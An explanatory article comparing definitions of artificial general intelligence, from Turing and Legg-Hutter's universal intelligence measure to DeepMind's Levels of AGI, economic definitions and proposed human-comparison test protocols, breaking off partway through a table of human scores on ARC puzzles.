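# Criteria for artificial general intelligence: recall, transfer, learning from new experience and embodiment

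## Narrow and general AI, and four proposed criteria

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with a human-like breadth of ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, is competent only at the tasks or domain it was built or trained for, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers broadly accept this distinction but disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be to count as AGI and what to measure to find out. Four proposed criteria recur: recall, transfer, learning from new experience, and embodiment.

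The question became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed AGI had arrived with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He named no test and left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

### Skill and breadth

Machines are hard to rank on a single scale of intelligence because, as Musser argues in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the level of intelligence and its generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it multiplies large numbers faster and more accurately than any person but can do nothing else. Similarly, a good chess program beats every grandmaster but cannot do arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learn from a huge stock of text to predict what comes next, were general but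 barely articulate. They would attempt a recipe, a translation or a sonnet on request, but did most of them badly.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the same idea into a 2023 grading scheme called "Levels of AGI". As quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the scheme defines performance as depth, or how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality as breadth, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", with skill at the 99th percentile in a single game.

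This definition of breadth has an awkward consequence. Suppose a test has N tasks, a system scores sᵢ on task i, and τ is the score that counts as competent. Breadth is then the share of tasks on which the system clears the bar:

B(τ) = (number of tasks with sᵢ ≥ τ) / N

A claim that a system is "general" means little unless the speaker specifies the tasks and the passing score. In a made-up example with ten tasks, each scored out of 100, a calculator gets 100 for arithmetic and 0 for everything else, while an early language model gets 30 on all ten. If the passing score is 25, the calculator's breadth, or the share of tasks it passes, is 0.1 and the language model's is 1. If the passing score is 50, the language model's breadth falls to 0, below the calculator's. The DeepMind paper did not settle which tasks to use or how many a system must pass to count as general rather than narrow, as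 Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* pointed out. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who dislike the scheme's yes-or-no treatment of generality and propose five grades of breadth.

A system trained on a single task can still have broad abilities. Language models start by training only to predict the next word, much as a chess engine trains on chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that predicting the next word is special because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Language models, already broad, have since become more skilled. OpenAI's examples for Astra, listed in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), include laying out a circuit board, drafting a tax return and helping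 to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

People are not perfectly general either. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that most humans estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. These points weigh heavily against promises of unlimited generality, but less against the modest claim that a machine's abilities are about as broad as a person's.

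### From the imitation game to the term AGI

The idea is much older than the name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

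The imitation game tests breadth because the typed questions can be about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. But the game also tests how closely a machine resembles a human. In Turing's example, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. An instant correct answer would have looked more suspicious. Turing granted that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose for that reason, but replied that this objection would not apply to a machine that won. Pennachin and Goertzel therefore treat the game as a sufficient but not necessary criterion for AGI, and note that some theorists deny it is even sufficient.

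Turing's paper also proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, a less famous idea that matters more here. He wanted a quicker method than writing a program for the game by hand. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. (Working every day, they would write roughly 1.1 billion digits, close to the billion he thought the game would require.) He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine, and Turing used this point against the old objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

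John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the advice taker in "Programs with Common Sense", a paper he presented in November 1958 and published in 1959. In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives an order, such as "add these two numbers", while a declarative sentence states a fact, such as "the car is in the garage", and the program has to work out what follows from it. This would let users give the program new knowledge without rewriting its code. At that stage the advice taker was a design, and McCarthy was still working on the programming language for it.

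Much of the field later turned to single tasks, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue became the symbol of that work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers who regretted this narrower focus adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term a put-down of everyone else. She points out that the supposedly narrow work on games later helped to advance machine intelligence.

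The earliest known use of the phrase comes from a 1997 paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, meant by it systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to pick up general knowledge and think with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. Such a system need not resemble a brain or be conscious. What mattered to Gubrud was that it could replace people, whether in running a mine or in planning a battle. (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which takes out most of what worried him.)

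Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again without knowing of Gubrud. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He found the title too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions and thought Legg's was the best. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give the year as 2001.

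In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) loosely define AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. The last requirement is the most demanding. Designers could in principle meet much of the rest by building in enough knowledge, but no amount of built-in knowledge counts as learning to solve a new problem.

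### Four criteria

Recall is the retrieval of stored information, whether from training or later experience. Suppose a user tells an office assistant program on Monday that a colleague is allergic to peanuts. The program passes if it leaves out the peanut satay when it orders the team's lunch on Friday. It fails if it orders the satay, even if it can name the capital of every country. Burnell and colleagues include memory among ten faculties in which they think an AGI system should match humans. Recall alone is weak evidence of general intelligence, since any database can retrieve stored information.

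Transfer is how learning one task affects performance or learning speed in another. For example, someone who can drive a car can drive a van after a few minutes of practice. A pupil who can solve every equation in the textbook, but not the same equation in a word problem about fencing a garden, has failed to transfer what they learned. Mitchell raises a similar concern about giving machines the bar exam and other tests written for people. A machine could get a good score through flexible ability or by repeating its training data, and it may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

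Unprogrammed experience offers a lesson that the designers neither built into the system nor trained it on. A new tenant learns from such experience when she notices that the shower runs cold whenever the neighbours do their washing, and starts getting up earlier. Nobody told her this, and she could not have learned it in another flat. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under the same low sofa every afternoon fails this criterion because it doesn't learn from the experience. In practice, learning from new experience is hard to separate from transfer. The tenant's general knowledge of plumbing surely helped her, but the fact about this shower was new. Pennachin and Goertzel emphasise this ability and hold that only a system capable of learning, especially on its own and step by step, can be intelligent.

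Embodiment differs from the other criteria because it concerns what a system has as well as what it can do. An embodied system has a physical or simulated body through which it senses and acts. The "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home, find the kitchen and the equipment, and make a pot of coffee. A chatbot that can write correct instructions for brewing coffee would still fail because it has no body to carry them out.

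Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence requires physical ability. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a generally intelligent machine to both read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped the physical requirement once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That timing gives some reason to suspect that the requirement was dropped for convenience. *Defining AI Agents* reports a middle position, that physical ability makes a system more general but is not necessary for generality.

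### Weights, context and notes

To apply any of this to a language model one has to know where the model keeps what it has learned. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. These start out more or less random. In training, software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with fragments of words, or tokens.) The software then scores the prediction against the word that really came next:

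loss = −ln p(actual next word)

If the text reads "water boils at a hundred degrees" and the network gave "degrees" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it would have been 0.11. The software calculates which direction to shift each weight to reduce the loss, then shifts them all very slightly. After trillions of words, the weights encode grammar, facts and ways of solving problems, though nobody typed these in or can point to the one weight that holds a given fact. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks that reward success, which changes the weights further.

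After training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. In use, the model takes in the user's text, produces probabilities for the next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Conversations don't change the weights unless the developers later collect some of them and train the model on them.

A model can still learn during a conversation. If a user explains that in a certain game "blick" means turn left and "dorp" means go back, a capable model will then follow a string of such commands. This adaptation to information in the current input, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. It lasts only while the explanation stays in the input, whose maximum length is called the context window, so the user would have to explain the words again in a new conversation.

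External notes are a way round this. Software outside the model saves a line to a file, such as "colleague allergic to peanuts", and pastes it into the input in a later session. If the office assistant starts a fresh conversation on Friday, the allergy is not in its weights and Monday's text is gone, so it gets the lunch order right only if somebody has set up such notes.

### The model and the system around it

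Whether the assistant passed therefore depends on whether the test is of the model or the system. The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus its standing instructions, search tools, saved notes, permission to act on a computer and sometimes other models it can call. The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-6 Astra is a model that can run inside it.

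Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They note that developers often do not disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that a result for the bare model would not represent what people use. They add that the human brain also has modules. They acknowledge a drawback: the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness (the software and tools around it), as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

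This drawback is serious for the four criteria. A search tool can make a model that has stored very little appear to have excellent recall. If a developer writes the strategy for a puzzle into the harness, programmed behaviour can look like learning. Yet a test of the weights alone would ignore the system's notes, and people also use notes, such as diaries, to remember things. Anyone who reports that an AI "remembered" or "learned" something ought to say whether the knowledge was in the weights, the current input or the notes, and who put it there.

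## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, because people could ask them for almost anything. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) placed the same chatbots at the lowest of five levels, on the view that a system that attempts any sum but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns paid work, no AGI existed. These judgements all rest on much the same facts about what chatbots could do.

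Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. An assistant that cannot fill in a Portuguese tax return today but could learn how from the official handbook by Monday would meet a definition that requires only the ability to learn the task, but not one that requires the ability to do it already. OpenAI's definition requires a system to be able to do the tasks already, whereas the roboticist Murray Shanahan's, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires only that an AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

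### Matching human cognition

The most popular definitions compare machines with people. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, where "cognitive" means non-physical. Burnell and colleagues divide cognitive ability into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has a similar aim but uses ten domains from a psychological theory of human abilities.

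People are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, and they can take the same test as the machine. Burnell and colleagues also expect a serious weakness in any one faculty to show up in ordinary work. An accountant's AI assistant with excellent reasoning but poor metacognition might present its guesses as confidently as its calculations.

"Human-level" has no fixed meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. It concludes that the phrase is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. One solution is to specify which people the machine is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as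 the machine. A result then takes the form "better than 70 per cent of this sample at reasoning". This works well enough for measurement, but every result is about a particular sample, and a headline that doesn't mention the sample omits most of what was found.

The sample can change the answer a great deal. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. On a translation from Finnish, the typical adult in most countries would score close to zero, so a feeble translation program would beat the median of a general sample and lose badly to people who know Finnish. (Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers, so the same researchers have used both yardsticks within three years.)

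The number of faculties a definition covers also matters. In one of Burnell and colleagues' examples, a system scores above the human median in all ten faculties, which most people would fail to do. If the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. Mental abilities are positively correlated, which raises the share, but even with bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be one in eleven.

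Other critics object to using human ability as the standard. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argues that matching people is not enough if the machine had to read the whole internet first. He thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn better. François Chollet had a similar concern and based his definition on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

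### Performance across all environments

Legg had also tried to remove people from the definition altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a fly, a person or a chess computer. From a collection of expert definitions they distilled the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned it into a formula:

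Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that uses the history so far to pick the next action. An environment, μ, is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.

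One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in round k+1 whatever it does, and receives a reward of 2^(−k−1). Over the two rounds, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that looks only one step ahead cannot discover this by planning, so its expected total reward, V, is low.

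K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for far more than complex ones.

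Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter justify their choice with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because a preference for simplicity counts as part of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter want agents with that preference to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

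A toy case with only three environments, of complexity 2, 3 and 5, makes the effect of the weighting visible.

| Agent | K = 2 (weight 0.25) | K = 3 (weight 0.125) | K = 5 (weight 0.031) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 |
| Expert in the two harder environments | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.156 |

The specialist scores highest, though it is useless in two of the three environments. The simplest environment carries about 62 per cent of the weight, so the generalist would have to score above 0.615 in every environment to overtake the specialist. The agent that has mastered both of the harder environments scores lowest. This is a problem for a measure of breadth, and the full version also favours success in simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a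 complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score comes almost entirely from the simpler ones.

The toy case exaggerates the specialist's advantage. The full sum includes many simple environments, and a specialist earns reward in few of them. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which scores very low because it can only play chess, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed, because that program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. The ranking is sensible if intelligence means flexibility, although the table-keeping program would never learn to play chess decently.

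The choice of reference computer is a bigger problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. For many purposes this hardly matters, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching computers changes K by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter expected the constant to be small for any reasonable machine. But each environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024. Suppose the agents stay the same, but on another computer the first and third toy environments swap complexities. The specialist falls from 0.25 to 0.031, and from first place to last. The generalist stays at 0.244, and the expert in the other two environments rises from 0.156 to 0.375 and takes first place.

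Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They did this by choosing a machine that gives overwhelming weight to an environment where any departure from the agent's behaviour brings zero reward from then on. They also showed that AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can come close to the lowest possible score on another.

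Allowing only "natural" machines would exclude these plainly rigged ones, but nobody has managed to define "natural". Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they can imitate each other, which produced no stable answer. Accepting only machines with short translation programs to and from a trusted machine still leaves the problem of choosing the trusted one. Hutter himself, as a co-author of the proof, calls the score "entirely subjective".

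Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate K for every string. The direct way to find the shortest program for a string is to run all the shorter candidates and see what they print, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. No other method would work either. Suppose a 10,000-bit routine could compute K for any string. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The routine cannot exist, because the whole program would be not much longer than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print.

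Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity, K, with measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, which makes them computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does this with letter series. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has one of 12. Legg and Hutter criticize the test because the test-taker only predicts and never has to act.

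Legg and Hutter also deny that a definition has to double as a test. No set of checks can prove that a sequence of digits is random, since they could all miss a deeper pattern, but mathematicians do not redefine "random" as "passes our checks". This is a good defence of the measure as an ideal, and people still use it as one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as a hypothetical scale from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, and argues that a continuous scale makes an exact threshold for AGI unnecessary. But the measure does not help anyone who has to decide whether a particular product has crossed the threshold. Its more practical legacy may be Chollet's definition, which *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) traces back to Legg and Hutter.

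### Economic substitution

An employer would care more about whether the machine can do the job. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed something similar in 2005, when he wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues).

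Nilsson's definition requires a machine that can do people's jobs, while OpenAI's requires one that does most of them better than people and with little supervision. Nilsson's also covers physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The definition in OpenAI's charter might cover them too, but Morris and colleagues note that the company closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not have physical work in mind.

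Morris and colleagues credit the charter's definition with judging a system by what it achieves, regardless of its internal workings, and with offering economic value as a possible unit of measurement. But the charter does not specify whether "most economically valuable work" should be measured by the number of people doing it or by the money they earn. In a town with 60 clerks on £30,000 a year and 40 surgeons on £120,000, a system that outperformed every clerk and no surgeon would outperform workers who hold 60 per cent of the jobs but earn only 27 per cent of the pay.

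The main objection is that pay is a poor guide to intelligence. Comforting a friend, for example, takes emotional intelligence but earns nothing. Morris and colleagues raise this objection and partly answer it by pointing out that emotional intelligence can also help somebody run a company, and that creativity sells films. They accept that the definition covers some of these abilities indirectly, through paid work, but doubt that it covers all of them.

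They also worry about deployment. If a system counts as AGI only once it has taken over the work, a licensing law or a strike could keep it from qualifying without changing the system. They propose asking whether a system could do the work, rather than whether anyone has let it. This seems right, but it again requires a test. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no such test can be complete, because the list of jobs keeps growing. The list also shrinks, because employers stop paying people for a job once machines do it cheaply. A test based on current jobs will therefore always consist of whatever machines still do badly. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs at a stated date.

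Two tests show that estimates of how much work AI can do depend heavily on what counts as a piece of work. In OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month later, consists of whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The best system delivered acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Much of the gap is probably due to how the work is defined and presented. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while a freelance project involves many steps and often several kinds of software. In autumn 2025, it was therefore defensible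 to say either that AI could do half the work or that it could do almost none. Both results are more than a year old and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Burnell and colleagues treat tests on real work as a complement to their own tests of separate faculties. The first can predict economic effects, and the second can help explain why a system failed.

### Graded levels

Much of the quarrel comes from having to answer yes or no. Morris and colleagues compare AGI to driverless cars, for which engineers long ago replaced "does it drive itself?" with a numbered scale. Their ladder has five rungs above "No AI", and at each rung they distinguish narrow systems from general ones. These were their placements in September 2023:

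| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
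| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system has to reach the stated performance on most cognitive tasks, though it can do much better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it was weak at mathematics and unreliable on facts.

The ladder makes rival definitions of AGI comparable. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1, Legg's and Shanahan's at level 2, and OpenAI's at level 4. Two people who argue about whether a machine "is AGI" may therefore agree completely about the machine but have different levels in mind. Anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should say which level they mean.

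Unlike OpenAI, Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the definition and rate it on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. They reason that a very capable system might still work best, or most safely, as an adviser. But they do consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, since nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, along with knowing when to ask for help.

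The scheme lacks an actual test. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be a very high share of tasks, but probably not 100 per cent, because people are inconsistent too. They also want testers to keep adding tasks. Under their approach, a claim is easier to refute than to confirm, because refuting it only requires finding things that people can typically do and the machine cannot. Gary Marcus instead offered a short fixed list. According to *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, he would accept a single system that succeeds at three of five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. This threshold is at least clear, though a system could meet it without attempting the cooking task. Morris and colleagues accept that failing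 such tasks may rule a system out as AGI, but they doubt that success is enough to show that it qualifies.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) questions the neutrality of "Levels of AGI", listing it among accounts that are only "purportedly" modest attempts at a common language. The suspicion has some basis, because Morris and colleagues want tests to use tasks that people value, and somebody has to decide which people and which values. They partly acknowledge this, and give the need for a wide range of perspectives as a reason for not proposing a test themselves.

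Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel give breadth a ladder of its own, alongside others for autonomy, impact on the environment and complexity of goals. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* their ladder for breadth starts from zero, for a system that can do nothing, and has five levels above that:

1. Mastery of one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives.
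2. Mastery of a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
3. Success in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic.
4. Success in most domains of human cognition.
5. The full range of human cognitive tasks.

On one scale of generality, AlphaGo is at level 1 and the 2022 version of ChatGPT is at level 3. The levels separate systems that a simple split between narrow and general would group together. For example, a program that plays every board game is broader than AlphaGo but still far from general.

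However, whether a system reaches level 4 depends on how one counts domains. Suppose a system succeeds at language, mathematics and programming but fails at social and spatial reasoning. It succeeds in three of five domains, a majority, so it reaches level 4. If somebody splits social reasoning into three domains and spatial reasoning into two, the same system succeeds in three of eight and drops to level 3. More levels give a finer description, but people still need to agree on a list of tasks.

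### Rejecting the concept

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the search is misguided because human intelligence is not general. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers, which suggests that "easy" reflects human history more than the task itself. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is good only by human standards, since programs that beat him are not especially hard to write. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

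Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. They hold that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues are not sure this is true, but argue that it would not matter if it were, because a person with a finite life and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

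Goldfeder and colleagues are surely right that people can do only a sliver of all possible tasks, but this may be a problem only for those who claim that human intelligence is universal. The chess example shows that human skill has a low ceiling, which concerns depth rather than breadth. Carlsen can also cook, argue and learn a language, which a chess program cannot do. If AGI means having roughly the breadth of a person, that difference still matters, however small a share of all possible tasks either can do. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this sort of reply. They object that the name for a whole field's goal matters, because a field that takes people as its model of generality may end up building imitation people and neglecting useful things that people cannot do.

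Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered critics who cited the theorem by pointing out that it counts all problems equally, while their formula gives simple ones more weight. They conceded that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but knew of none. For definitions limited to what humans can do, the practical question is whether training on many tasks helps or hurts. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that it can help when tasks share a structure and can hurt when they compete for the network's capacity. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and think that different AIs should fold proteins and fold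 laundry.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. This has an advantage over a checklist, because nobody needs to test every skill separately. But a tester still has to choose which new tasks to time, a difficulty AGI also has, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* recommends that the field give up AGI as its guiding goal. Dropping the term would not make a system much easier to judge, since a buyer or a regulator would still want to know how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

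### The four criteria under each definition

Few of these definitions name recall, transfer, learning from new experience and embodiment, so most entries below are inferences from their wording. "Requires" means a system could not meet the definition, or get a high score, without the ability. "Permits" means the ability may help but is not necessary, and "ignores" means the ability makes no difference in itself.

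| Definition | Recall | Transfer | Learning from new experience | Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognition: Burnell and colleagues | Requires | Requires: the test tasks are new to the system | Requires | Permits |
| All environments: Legg and Hutter | Requires: the agent must use its history | Permits: the agent starts each environment afresh, so only transfer within one counts | Requires | Ignores |
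| Paid work: OpenAI's charter | Requires | Permits: several specialised systems could divide the work | Permits | Permits |
| Paid work: Nilsson | Requires | Permits | Permits | Requires: people get paid for physical work |
| Levels of AGI: Morris and colleagues | Requires | Permits | Requires | Permits: physical skill adds breadth |
| Levels of breadth: Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Requires at level 5 | Permits | Requires at level 5, since people can learn | Ignores |
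| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Goldfeder and colleagues | Requires | Permits: it would speed up learning | Requires | Requires: "any task humans can do" includes physical ones |

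## Setting fair test conditions

Any comparison between a machine and people depends on which tasks, comparison group, tools and number of attempts the testers choose beforehand. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose that testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then work out what share of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile with a score for each faculty, so a system could be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning.

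### The tasks

Each task should isolate one ability. If a planning problem is written in dense legal English, a low score may reflect only poor reading. The tasks should vary in format, because a quirk of format can raise or lower scores. They should also vary in difficulty, because machines fail at some things that people find easy. Testers should keep the items private, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. Independent auditing matters for DeepMind too, since its parent company sells models that would be ranked by such tests.

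Few suitable tests exist, and many of the good ones are public. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps. Their protocol is still a plan for measuring AGI. They illustrate its profiles with three hypothetical systems and have not given a verdict on any product.

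### The people

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind limit their sample to adults who have finished upper secondary school. They reason that real work relies on knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. This is a sensible standard for an office assistant, but it is stricter than a comparison with all adults. Suppose that half of all adults have finished upper secondary school, and that a system outscores 40 per cent of that half and everyone in the other half. The system would fall below the sample's median even though it beats 70 per cent of all adults.

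Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, prefer to compare machines with the whole world population. On their scales, each step up in difficulty divides the share of people who succeed by a fixed number. If that number is ten, one person in ten can solve a problem at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so they give a language model the results of existing tests, with details of who took them, and have it estimate how everyone else would do. The best versions of this method made only small errors in predicting the results of groups that had taken the tests, but the baseline for people whom no one has tested is still only the model's estimate.

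Once testers have chosen the people, they must turn many scores into one standard. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave people puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. On the harder set of 400 puzzles, 946 people had three attempts at each puzzle they received, but 242 dropped out before the end. The table compares several versions of the human score with an imaginary system that solves 66 per cent.

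| Human standard | Score | System at 66 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ignoring the puzzles that drop-outs never tried | 64.2 | Slightly ahead |
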